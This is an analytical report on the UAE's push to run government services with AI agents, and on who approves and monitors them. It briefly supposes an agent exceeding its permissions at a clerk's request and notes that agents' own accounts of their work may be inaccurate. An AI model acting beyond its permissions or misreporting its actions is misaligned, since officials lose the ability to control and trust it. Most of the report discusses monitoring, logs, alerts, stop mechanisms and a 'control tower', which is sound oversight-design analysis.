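Ministries had guidance on AI before the agentic project began. The UAE Ministry of Cabinet Affairs' *Adoption Guideline in Government Services* is a public document in English for the UAE government and any agency that delivers public services. It is undated but uses an international ranking from 2022, so it probably appeared that year or soon after. Its aims are to raise awareness, harmonise efforts, speed up results and maintain a collection of use cases, but they do not include enforcement. About four of its more than 120 pages cover risk management.

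The guideline's case for keeping people involved is also dated. It rested on the premise that machines could handle only narrow tasks, so that collaboration between people and machines was crucial and AI remained "an extension of human capabilities". Its example of basic automation was passport renewal. An agent that plans and completes a whole application weakens this argument. Other good reasons to keep an officer involved, such as the applicant's right to an explanation, still hold because they do not depend on the machine being limited.

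The 2024 Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence is broader, with twelve principles that include human oversight and accountability and apply to the private sector as well as to government. The charter is public, but it is a statement of principles and carries no penalties. An officer who wanted to see refusals before they went out could cite its principle of human oversight, but the ministry would not have to give the officer enough time to read them.

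### Orders, laws and software

The Cabinet has been firmer on other matters. On 25 November it ordered all federal entities to connect their services to the assistant, mira, on timetables that the Cabinet approves, Al Bayan reported. The order does not cover how the assistant should treat people.

Self-driving vehicles are a closer comparison. In September the Cabinet approved a resolution with controls for inspecting, registering and licensing them, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Searches found no resolution requiring an AI agent to pass an inspection before it works on people's applications. Regulating cars first is reasonable because a car can kill someone, but the vehicle resolution's inspections, register and licences that need renewing could all be adapted to agents that decide individual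 cases.

The first binding law may be in health care. According to Dubai Media Office, the Cabinet approved in May the drafting of a federal law on AI in the health sector that would cover the licensing of systems, safety standards, patients' rights and liability. It would apply to medical systems, so it would not cover services such as residence permits.

Agents may soon help make rules as well. At the September meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its own decisions with the support of agentic AI, "within a governed framework", to keep work moving and speed up decisions. Dubai Media Office did not describe the framework. The Cabinet's AI adviser, which will support the system, draws on an approved set of sources and must protect the confidentiality of Cabinet business. Neither limit specifies how closely ministers must read a decision that agents helped to prepare.

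FedAI could be a stronger control than any of the documents. Under the November strategy, at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems are to run within secure government infrastructure, according to Gokulan. If most agents ran on a single platform, its operators could cut an agent off from the residence system or log every step it took. Officials have described FedAI as secure, sovereign, cheaper and faster, but the published descriptions do not mention such controls. The agent control tower that Al Olama described in October is another technical tool, meant for following agents' decisions.

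The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Item | Kind | Who has to act | Public text | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% target | Target | Federal entities | Announcements | Affects assessments of ministers and entities |
| Services code, records policy and data sharing policy | Cabinet policies | Mainly federal entities | None found | None found |
| Guide to digital projects | Guidance | Federal entities | None found | None found |
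| May framework of roles | Cabinet decision | Each ministry and federal entity | Summary only | None found |
| August 2026 design guide | Guidance | Service teams in federal entities | Yes, in Arabic | None found |
| AI adoption guideline | Guidance | Government and public service agencies | Yes | None found |
| 2024 AI charter | Principles | Developers and users of AI | Yes | None |
| November strategy | Strategy with targets | Federal entities | None found | None found |
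| Direction to connect to mira | Cabinet order | All federal entities | Summary only | None found |
| FedAI | Technical tool | Federal entities that build or run agents | Descriptions only | Not applicable |

The published material states a consequence only for failing to adopt agents or adopting them too slowly, not for launching them too early. The training track gives staff similar incentives by linking training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews. An official who delayed an agent for another month of tests might suffer for it. Ordinary UAE law still applies to officials and their decisions, but it was not written with agents in mind.

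### Calls for operational controls

Aben Pagar, head of digital risk consulting at Konexo, argued that many governance frameworks in the Gulf are well written at the strategic level but "still maturing" in daily operations, as Computer Weekly reported in June in *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*. He wanted organisations to identify where they use AI, classify each use by its impact and sensitivity, and assign every system an owner. He also wanted people to be able to get an explanation of a decision that AI has influenced and, where necessary, challenge it.

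The UAE has done some of this, at least internally. The first phase of the project included a survey of services, operations and tasks, which could form the basis of Pagar's inventory, and officials have discussed task classification. It is less clear whether each agent has a designated owner. Under the May framework, the minister or head of each entity leads its project team, but the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs alone had about 140 assistants by then, too many for a minister who nominally owns them all to know much about any one.

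A month earlier Manish Ranjan, a research director at the market research firm IDC, had proposed keeping a "human in the loop by design". Governments would decide in advance which decisions can be fully automated, which need human review and which must be led by people, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. Ranjan also wanted continuing audits of the models as well as tests before launch, because of the risk of bias in a population with so many languages and cultures. For example, an agent might pass its tests in formal Arabic and English but misread applications written in the imperfect English of a Bengali or Malayalam speaker, an error that only checks on real cases would be likely to reveal.

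Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told the same publication that 50% was achievable if the government counted services that AI only assists. He thought trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Several of these commentators work for firms that sell related services. Konexo offers risk consulting and belongs to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland. Nasser Ali Khasawneh of Eversheds Sutherland, the other expert in the June article, thought the government would set clearer expectations about how controls work in practice. IDC sells research and advice on technology. Deloitte advises governments on AI, and its consultants talked with Al Hammadi (2026), in *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, about keeping humans in control of Abu Dhabi's agents. These commercial interests are a reason to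 be careful with claims that governance needs a large new programme of work. They are a weaker reason to doubt Pagar's idea of a named owner, because a ministry could put that in place with a spreadsheet.

### The World Economic Forum report and officials' replies

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, has been more complimentary. Its report on agentic AI in government presented the federal government's human resources assistant as a leading international model, according to *World Economic Forum Highlights UAE Model for Agentic AI in Government Transformation*, an article in Al Jundi, a magazine of the UAE's Ministry of Defence. The Forum launched the report with the Global Government Technology Centre and Capgemini, a consulting company that sells AI services to governments. Bin Taliah took part in the launch discussion.

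The assistant serves more than 50,000 employees and automatically resolved over 80% of their enquiries about human resources law and policy. It also handles routine transactions for them. This is evidence that the system is in use, but its use is fairly safe because an employee who gets a wrong answer about annual leave can ask a colleague in human resources. The 80% figure does not show how many of the automatic answers were right.

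The report's wider finding seems to support the 50% target. Its framework rates 70 government functions by how much agentic AI could do and how complex it would be to introduce, and about half combine fairly high potential with manageable complexity. The most ready functions included cybersecurity monitoring, public information and monitoring the performance of computer systems. None of these involves deciding whether a person gets a permit. The report also recommended starting gradually with functions of manageable risk, and stressed accountability, legal clarity and effective human oversight.

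Al Gergawi described the report as an international endorsement of the level the UAE government had reached, and repeated the 50% target. Al Jundi's article records no response from him to the recommendations on oversight. Other officials have addressed the subject in general terms. In September, Sheikh Mansour said the UAE must be able to lead the change "efficiently and responsibly", Aletihad reported. The UAE Government's portal mentions establishing "clear governance frameworks". Searches found no official reply to the experts in Computer Weekly.

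Similar concerns have come from within the UAE's institutions. In an interview, *Human oversight, public trust key as AI can now act* (Alzaabi, 2026), Sumaya Al Hajeri, a public policy fellow of the country's National Experts Programme, said that governments need practical frameworks for deciding who is accountable when an AI system acts. She wanted people to remain "meaningfully in the loop" for decisions that significantly affect individuals, and presented this as a way to support innovation. A government newspaper published the interview four months after the target was announced, so officials are probably aware of the issue.

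The next document may be a set of Global Principles for Strategy in the Agentic AI Era, which the UAE and the World Economic Forum are developing, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Shaping strategy in the Agentic AI era*. The Forum held up the government's assistant as a model, but it is also the government's partner, so its praise is less independent than Al Gergawi's response suggests. The Forum cannot bind a ministry, so the principles will be guidance unless the Cabinet turns them into rules.

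## Who approves an action before it happens

A father asks a government assistant to renew his daughter's residence permit. The assistant finds her record and shows him the form and the fee, and he taps to confirm. An officer then looks at the application and approves the renewal. Months earlier, a senior manager had approved the authority's use of the assistant for permits.

The father consented, as a customer, to a step that the assistant takes in his name. The officer approved the permit using the state's power to decide who may live in the country. The manager approved the deployment of an agent, which affected thousands of families whose files the manager would never see. None of these approvals can replace another. For example, if the officer had refused the permit, the father's tap on a button would not have meant that he agreed to the refusal.

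A government that promises human approval could mean any of the three. The customer's consent is the easiest for the government to arrange, because the customer does the work of approving the action.

### The customer's consent

Under the August 2026 design guide, the assistant should get consent before any action, Al Bayan reported. Taken literally, "any action" would include looking up a record, so a renewal with twelve steps would need twelve confirmations, and most people would stop reading after the first few. A service team is more likely to show one summary and ask once. That is easier to use, but a single tap then approves the use of personal data, the payment and the submission, so a customer who objects to one of them has to abandon the whole request.

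The confirmation step also has to give customers a chance to catch errors in the government's data, as filling in forms used to do. The Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology has cut the number of fields that customers complete from 275 to zero, its minister, Sultan Al Jaber, said in November, according to the Emirati news site 24. A factory owner who types in her own address has a chance to notice that the government holds an old one. When there are no fields to fill in, the confirmation screen may be the last place where she can catch the mistake, and she can do so only if it displays the data as well as a button.

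It is less clear how consent will work in mira, the assistant due in March 2027. Saseendran reported that mira will process requirements "proactively". An assistant that starts a renewal because a permit is about to expire has acted before the customer asked for anything. It could still respect the guide's principle by asking the customer before opening the file and again before submitting anything. Searches found no public description of when mira will stop and ask.

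The guide does provide for a government specialist to take over if a case is unusual or a system fails. The specialist receives the full details of the request and the steps already completed, so the customer doesn't have to explain it again. This is sensible, but the specialist's role is to help with stalled requests. Al Bayan's account doesn't mention officials approving decisions or institutions approving an agent before it goes into service.

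### What UAE sources say about an official's approval

The most definite statement on decisions comes from *Human-centric AI* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine The Week, which says officials remain responsible for "exercising judgment over consequential matters". The article quotes no official and cites no rule for this, and it doesn't define "consequential". Refusing a residence permit would surely qualify. A fine of 1,000 dirhams is harder to classify, since it is trivial for a bank but a serious loss for a cleaner.

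The UAE Government's portal refers to "permitted actions" and to human support "when needed", but does not specify who permits the actions or decides when support is needed. Searches found no federal list of decisions that require an official's approval. Ranjan of IDC proposed sorting decisions in a way that would produce one.

### What they say about approval to deploy

The government has published more about how ministries start using agents, but little about who could stop a launch. In May the Cabinet approved a list of federal services to convert in the first phase, with packages for citizens, residents, businesses and the wider public, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed*. The decision probably did not settle what each agent could do, because ministries were only beginning to plan most of the agents.

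Each ministry's project team is responsible for starting the work. Its members are leaders from services, operations, digital transformation and AI, according to Gulf Today's *UAE launches largest training programme in its history to train 80000 employees* (2026). A ministry could add a lawyer or an internal auditor, but the description doesn't require one. The team also sets the targets and indicators for assessing the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, so the people who want the launch to succeed also choose how to measure its success.

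The 90-day sprints make it harder to refuse to launch an agent. If tests on day 80 showed that an agent misread one application in fifty, the team could fix it in time, launch late or launch with the fault.

Some form of internal approval probably exists. ADGM Academy, the training arm of the Abu Dhabi Global Market financial zone, offers a six-week course in which officials redesign a real service from their own entity. They finish with a blueprint ready for "internal review, approval, and implementation planning". A course description is weak evidence of what ministries do, but Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council also reviewed projects that ministries had submitted for launch in September. Searches found no published criteria for internal approval or for the council's review.

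A ministry could require whoever approves an agent to sign a document listing the agent's tools and powers, its test results and the error rate at which the ministry would withdraw it. If something went wrong later, that document could be compared with what happened.

### "A person approves, so a person decides"

The usual argument for keeping a human in the loop is that whoever approves a decision has made it. Ministers have long signed letters that their staff drafted, and courts and parliaments treat those letters as the minister's own. On this view, an AI agent is a fast drafter, and an officer who approves its refusal of a permit is as responsible as one who wrote the refusal themselves.

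An officer approving an agent's proposal is comparable to a minister signing a colleague's draft only if the officer could have decided differently. The officer needs enough time to consider the file, the information to judge it, the authority to refuse the proposal, and an independent view of the case. A minister usually has some of each, and can also ask the colleague about the draft.

#### Time

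If a hypothetical authority made 10,000 decisions a day and an officer spent three minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take 500 hours a day. That would require about 71 officials, each reviewing for seven hours a day, before allowing for holidays or sick leave. At 30 seconds per decision, 12 officials would be enough, but they could do little more than glance at each file.

Many authorities would instead send officers only the cases that seem to need human review. For example, an agent might propose 9,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals, and mark 500 of the approvals as doubtful.

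| What officers review | Files a day | Hours at three minutes each | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 10,000 | 500 | About 71 |
| Refusals and doubtful approvals | 1,500 | 75 | About 11 |
| Refusals only | 1,000 | 50 | About 7 |

Reviewing only refusals and doubtful approvals saves about 60 posts. The authority could use some of those posts to make the reviews more thorough. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,500 files would take 250 hours, or about 36 officials. That is half the original number of officials, and each file would get more than three times as much attention.

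Nobody reads the other 8,500 approvals, so if 1% of them are wrong, the authority makes 85 mistaken approvals a day. A mistake hardly matters for a library card, but a mistaken licence to store chemicals could put neighbours at risk. Checking a sample afterwards would reveal some of these errors. The agent also chooses which approvals count as doubtful, so when it is confident but wrong, the approval is issued without human review.

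If officers review only adverse decisions, the authority needs to define "adverse". A one-year permit for someone who applied for two years is formally an approval, so no officer will review it unless the authority counts it as a partial refusal.

Even a review of refusals catches only the errors that officers notice. If 100 of the 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong and officers notice half of them, 50 people a day still receive a wrongful refusal that an official has approved. Officers who see only proposed refusals may also forget what an ordinary good application looks like.

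Faster services leave less time for human review. The industry ministry has shortened some transactions from five days to five minutes and made others instant, the site 24 reported. A three-minute review fits into a five-minute transaction only if the file never waits in a queue, and it can't fit into an instant one. But the ministry said the changes save about 14,600 staff hours a year, which would be enough for 292,000 three-minute reviews if it used the time that way.

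#### Information

An officer who sees only the agent's summary can check whether the agent's conclusion follows from it, but not whether the summary is right. If an applicant explained a gap in her employment in a letter and the agent left the letter out, the proposed refusal will look well founded. The officer needs the original documents, which take longer to read, so an authority that provides them without allowing more time may achieve very little.

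Approving an action in advance is harder with AI agents than with earlier software because agents choose their own steps. An officer may need to know which records the agent searched and which it didn't open.

#### Authority to refuse

Most approval screens will presumably let officers reject the agent's proposal, but their willingness to do so depends partly on how much trouble it causes them. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, an officer with 140 files to finish that day has a strong reason to approve.

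Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this in *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Some participants had to correct the errors they flagged, while others only had to flag them. The extra work made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The participants weren't officials, and they might have been more careful if someone's permit had been at stake. But correcting an error was also a small burden compared with annoying a manager. The UAE has linked assessments of ministers to the speed of adoption, so a department where officers reject a third of an agent's proposals may look as if it is failing, even though it might be reviewing them properly.

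An authority could reduce the problem by making approval and rejection take the same effort, for instance by asking officers for one sentence of reasons in either case. It would also need to protect officers whose rejections slow the service down.

#### Independence, and the evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If the bias is strong, an officer who has plenty of time, the full file and the authority to refuse may still approve whatever the system proposes.

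The best-known experiments in public administration did not find that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other information about the case. Some believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. In the second, however, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from a machine or a person.

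The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time no effect of stereotypes. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, based partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

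These results are only narrowly reassuring, because the experiment compared a machine with a human expert and could not show whether people followed both too readily. An authority that replaces a trusted colleague's advice with an agent's may be no worse off, but the reviewing officer may exercise little independent judgement in either case.

*"Just Like I Thought"* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), another Dutch experiment, gave 124 police officers AI recommendations, some with explanations. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations made no clear difference. Such officers do have an independent view, but their review is least useful when the agent's recommendation matches their own mistaken judgement.

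Later studies of other groups are less reassuring. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system (Gaudeul et al., 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI. An official under pressure to meet a target might behave similarly.

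Training may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The study had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice. The study was also small, but the participants were trained professionals working in their own field, and the UAE's plan to train 80,000 employees relies on training having some protective effect.

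*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people without AI. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and some could consult an AI assistant that was secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate the pattern. Members of the public solving puzzles differ greatly from visa officers, who know their rules and see similar cases every day. But visa officers rarely get immediate feedback, because an applicant who was wrongly refused may leave the country.

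Officials do not always defer to machines. The study with the largest group of civil servants found no extra deference, and the 2025 and 2026 studies that did find harm drew their participants from other groups. The earlier experiments, however, tested short predictions and recommendations, whereas an agent can present a complete file with a fluent argument for its conclusion. An authority would be unwise to assume that its officers are independent without testing them. It could do this by slipping a few files with known errors into the queue.

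Some designs can also make officers more independent. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied 199 people making decisions with AI advice. It compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, such as requiring an answer before the advice appeared. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but participants liked them least. They also take time, because an officer can't form a view in 30 seconds.

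The argument that the person who approves an action also decides it can hold in an office where 36 officials spend ten minutes on each difficult file, read the original documents and sometimes refuse. When 12 people approve 10,000 decisions a day, the approval mostly records who was on duty.

### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks governments rely on this argument far too much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

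Green makes two objections. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Second, because a person is nominally in charge, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that it might otherwise have had to reject, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails. A human in the loop can therefore make matters worse even if the reviewer does no harm in any single case.

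Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. In the permit example, he would rely much less on the officer and much more on the manager who approved the deployment.

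Other scholars see more value in the officer. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that besides catching errors, a person can keep a service running when the machine fails, give reasons for a decision, or treat the applicant with a dignity that software can't provide. They want lawmakers to state which of these roles the person has and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. By this reasoning, an officer who rarely catches an error may still be worth having, for example because a family facing refusal can speak to someone. But the authority should then acknowledge that this is the officer's role and find another way to catch errors.

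Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer the empirical objection more directly by setting out when oversight can work. The overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. An exhausted officer lacks the self-control to read carefully, and one who wants to clear the queue before a holiday lacks the right intentions.

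These replies weaken Green's first objection more than his second. They show that oversight can work if demanding conditions are met, but an agency could still claim the benefit of oversight without meeting them. Green's requirement of evidence before launch would address this, and a UAE ministry could adopt it now by timing its officers and testing them with planted errors. Democratic approval would be harder, since the Federal National Council can only make recommendations. Publishing each ministry's justification would at least let outsiders criticise it.

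### Canada's directive

Canada has a working system that combines approval by officials with approval to deploy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and applies to federal departments that use automation in administrative decisions. It covers systems that make recommendations or assessments as well as systems that make decisions, so a department can't avoid the rules by describing its system as support for staff.

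Before deploying a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The result places the system at one of four levels. The table shows the main differences between the levels in the 2019 text.

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Human involvement in each decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
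| I | Little impact, reversible and brief | Not required | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | Not required | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse, continuing | A person must make the final decision | The department's most senior civil servant |
| IV | Very high, irreversible, permanent | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

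The design reserves officials' time for the decisions that most need it. Under these rules, a simple licence renewal would probably fall at level I or II, and an agent could complete it alone. Revoking someone's right to live in the country would probably fall at level III or above, so an official would have to decide, and a named senior person would have to approve the system first. A ministry would not need 71 reviewers for 10,000 licence renewals, but it couldn't use the time saved to justify automating decisions to revoke residency.

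Canada's immigration department goes further with a tool that sorts visitor visa applications. According to the department's published assessment, the tool can approve the eligibility of routine applicants, and officers handle the rest. It can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. As in the earlier example, officers review adverse and doubtful cases, but here they don't start from a machine's proposal to refuse. This reduces the risk of automation bias, though an officer may still guess that a file the tool didn't approve has something wrong with it.

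The directive has weaknesses because departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems and can lower their scores by adding safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk gets 15% off its impact score. With that reduction, a system that scores 55%, just inside level III, would drop to level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The safeguards may justify the change, but a department that wants to avoid hiring reviewers has a reason to give answers that lower its score.

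At levels III and IV, the directive also depends on the conditions that make any human approval effective. An official could satisfy its wording by making the "final decision" in 30 seconds from an agent's summary. A UAE version could require a minimum review time, access to the original documents and regular tests with planted errors. These rules would fit well in the task classification that federal officials discussed in August, if it sorts decisions by how seriously they can harm someone.

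## Who watches the agents while they work

Managers approve an agent before it acts, but much can change afterwards. The supplier may update the model, or another ministry may rearrange a database the agent reads. An agent that passed its tests in January can be making mistakes by March, and the manager who approved it won't know unless someone is monitoring its work.

A human on the loop has to notice problems and step in. To do this, the person needs a register of the agents at work, a separate identity and limited permissions for each agent, logs of what it does, alerts when something looks wrong, and the power to pause it or switch it off. If one of these is missing, the rest can be nearly useless. For example, a supervisor who cannot pause an agent or switch it off cannot prevent further damage, even with perfect logs.

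### One request under supervision

Suppose a ministry uses an agent to renew engineers' professional licences, and a civil engineer applies on a Tuesday morning.

The ministry entered the agent in its register before launch. The entry lists the agent's job, the official who owns it, the model version, the systems it can reach and the date of its last test. Without a register, someone who noticed odd activity in the licensing database might spend hours finding out whose agent had caused it.

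The agent signs in to the database under its own account, which lets it read licences and degree records, renew a licence, and suspend one if the holder has no valid degree. It can't delete records or open tax files. If the agent used an officer's account instead, it would have all the officer's permissions, and the database would record the agent's actions under the officer's name.

Next, the agent looks up the engineer's degree. His university replaced its database overnight, and the new one lists him as Muhammad, but the spelling on his passport is Mohammed. The agent finds no match, treats the degree as missing and suspends his licence. The log shows the time of each step, the search the agent ran and the empty result. The empty result is the most useful entry because it helps a supervisor tell a spelling problem from a forged degree.

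A single suspension looks normal, so nobody notices at first. But by ten o'clock the agent has suspended 40 licences, and it usually suspends about three a day. Software that compares the count with the usual figure alerts the supervisor on duty.

She withdraws the agent's permission to suspend licences but lets it carry on with renewals. Switching it off completely would have delayed engineers whose records were in order, and could have left some without a licence after the agent had taken their fee. A ministry therefore needs a way to finish or undo incomplete cases before it relies on an off switch. Withdrawing the permission does not restore the licences of the 40 engineers who are already suspended.

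### Alerts, logs and their limits

The alert in this example was easy to interpret because 40 is so much more than three. Most faults are harder to spot. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Suppose also that monitoring software flags 90% of the requests it got wrong, along with some it got right.

| Correct cases flagged by mistake | Alerts a day | Alerts that are real errors | Staff time at four minutes each |
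|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 15% | 39 hours |
| 1% | 189 | 48% | 13 hours |

With the less precise software, a supervisor would find nothing wrong in about 11 of every 13 alerts and would soon expect to find nothing. The ministry would need about six people a day to read the alerts. The more precise software would cut that work by two thirds, but ten errors a day would go unflagged with either one.

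Agents' speed also makes them difficult to supervise. An agent that handles 10,000 requests in 24 hours completes about seven a minute, so a supervisor who takes an hour to respond lets roughly 400 more through. For actions that are hard to undo, it would be safer for the software to pause the agent before calling a person, even though some pauses will be unnecessary.

A database's record of a search is good evidence of what an agent did, and better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which may be inaccurate. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee. A ministry would be wise to have its databases and payment systems keep their own records, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

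### The agent control tower

In mid-October 2026 Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, told a panel in Dubai that the federal government has a system for tracking its agents. He also called for limits on autonomous weapons, and English-speaking readers were most likely to see that part of his remarks, since *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026) led with it.

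The fullest account of the system is Khalil's Arabic report in the daily Emarat Al Youm, in which Al Olama describes a federal "control tower" for AI agents used in government services. It records the agents' actions and how they reach decisions, and both AI systems and employees can audit those records continuously. It is meant to strengthen oversight and reduce the risk that agents stray from the course set for them.

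The Arabic name, برج مراقبة, is the ordinary term for an airport control tower, though مراقبة alone means "monitoring". Air traffic controllers monitor aircraft and can also order a pilot to wait. The minister's description, as Khalil reported it, covers recording and auditing. No official document found for this report specifies whether the tower's staff can stop an agent or which body they work for.

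#### Who might run it

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which Al Olama chairs, could plausibly operate the tower. The team that runs FedAI, the shared platform for agents, is another natural choice because it may already hold many of the logs. Or each ministry could watch its own agents and send the tower a summary.

The choice affects what happens when an alert comes in. Staff at a central tower could notice that agents in three ministries began failing on the same morning, which would suggest a problem with a shared model or database. But they would know less than a licensing officer about whether 40 suspensions in a morning is unusual. A sensible arrangement would let either the tower staff or the officer pause an agent, and require both to agree before it restarts.

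#### What its staff could see

Al Olama was speaking about agents used in government services. That clearly covers an agent that renews permits. It is less clear whether it covers agents for internal work, such as the procurement agent launched in May, or the roughly 140 assistants one ministry was already running on GovAI.

A register would settle this, but searches found no public list of federal agents. A survey of services, like the one in the project's first phase, doesn't show how many agents work on each. FedAI may help. In September Al Bayan described it as a system for federal entities to develop, adopt and operate agentic AI, and the Arabic word for "adopt", اعتماد, can also mean formal approval. If every agent needs approval to run on FedAI, its operators have the beginnings of a register. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, and the UK publishes records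 of algorithmic tools its departments use.

Even with a complete register, employees could read only a small part of the logs. Half of the federal government's yearly digital transactions would be about 422,000 a day, and spending three minutes on each would take around 3,000 officials. Three officials could check one in a thousand, which might be enough to notice a common fault in a busy service. But they would check an application for a permit with only 20 applicants a day about once every 50 days, so an agent could wrongly refuse people for weeks before anyone noticed. The tower's staff would do better to check a minimum number of cases from every service, and more from services where mistakes do the most harm.

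AI systems would therefore have to do most of the auditing, since they can read every log without tiring. But an auditing system built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors. If neither recognises Muhammad and Mohammed as the same name, the auditor will also treat the suspension as correct. A model from another supplier would be a better auditor, and the officials could test it with planted errors, as they could test human reviewers.

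The logs would also contain a lot of personal information, including people's visa, tax and family records, so the tower would need strict permissions of its own. An intruder could read those files and, if the tower can stop agents, shut down services across the country.

#### Whether it is operating

Al Olama spoke of the tower as something that exists. Sky News Arabia's *كيف تراقب الإمارات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026) presented his remarks as the UAE's first disclosure of it. That is stronger than a promise to build one, but there is little other evidence.

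Sheikh Mansour's council had met the day before and discussed staff training, the plan for launching agents in stages and a government policy on cybersecurity, Al Bayan reported. The official account of the meeting doesn't mention a tower, but this is weak evidence against the tower because such summaries leave a lot out. The account does suggest that most of the agents the tower would track had yet to launch.

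One later article, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), links the tower to the strategy the Cabinet approved in November, stating that most agentic systems would run "under an Agent Control Tower". Gokulan described the strategy's targets without mentioning the tower, so Faisal may have combined the strategy with the minister's October remarks. Faisal also wrote that AI and human reviewers would audit the tower itself, whereas in Khalil's account they audit the agents.

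The tower could be anything from a dashboard that tracks a few agents to a staffed control room. At the October panel, Al Olama urged governments to move from discussing the risks of AI to making clear commitments with dates. For the tower, a useful commitment would be to publish how many agents it monitors, how many alerts its staff receive, and how often they stop an agent.

### Comparison with Singapore's framework

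Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents, so it does not prove that Singapore's own ministries follow it, but it is a useful comparison because it covers supervision in practical detail.

| Point | Singapore's framework | The UAE's agent control tower |
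|---|---|---|
| Status | Published, voluntary | Described by a minister, no official text found |
| Identity | Each agent has its own, linked to a person or department responsible for it | No detail found |
| Permissions | Only what the task needs, and no more than the person delegating it has | No detail found |
| Logs | Cover agents' actions, with priority for risky ones such as payments and changes to databases | Cover agents' actions and decision-making |
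| Checking | Automated monitoring and people, with regular checks on whether human oversight works | AI systems and employees, continuously |
| Alerts | Thresholds set in advance, with a planned response | No detail found |
| Stopping | Pause an agent for review after a serious alert, and be able to take it offline | No detail found |

The minister's description and Singapore's guidance are most alike on logs and checking, where both combine software with people. The minister's description is arguably more ambitious, because continuous auditing across a whole government would reveal faults that no single organisation could see. Singapore's guidance leaves each organisation to monitor its own agents.

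The framework is much more specific about what should follow an alert. In the licensing example, the ministry would have decided in advance that a sudden rise in suspensions pauses the agent, so the supervisor wouldn't have to wonder whether she was allowed to pause it. This matters because the government assesses ministers on the speed of adoption, so an official who must use her own judgment has reason to wait for more evidence before stopping a popular service. A written threshold gives her some protection if the alarm proves false.

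Singapore's limit on permissions would also help with a problem specific to agents. A junior clerk who can't cancel a residence permit could ask an agent to do it, and a badly designed one with wide access might comply. Under Singapore's approach, an agent working for the clerk could take only the actions the clerk is allowed to take.

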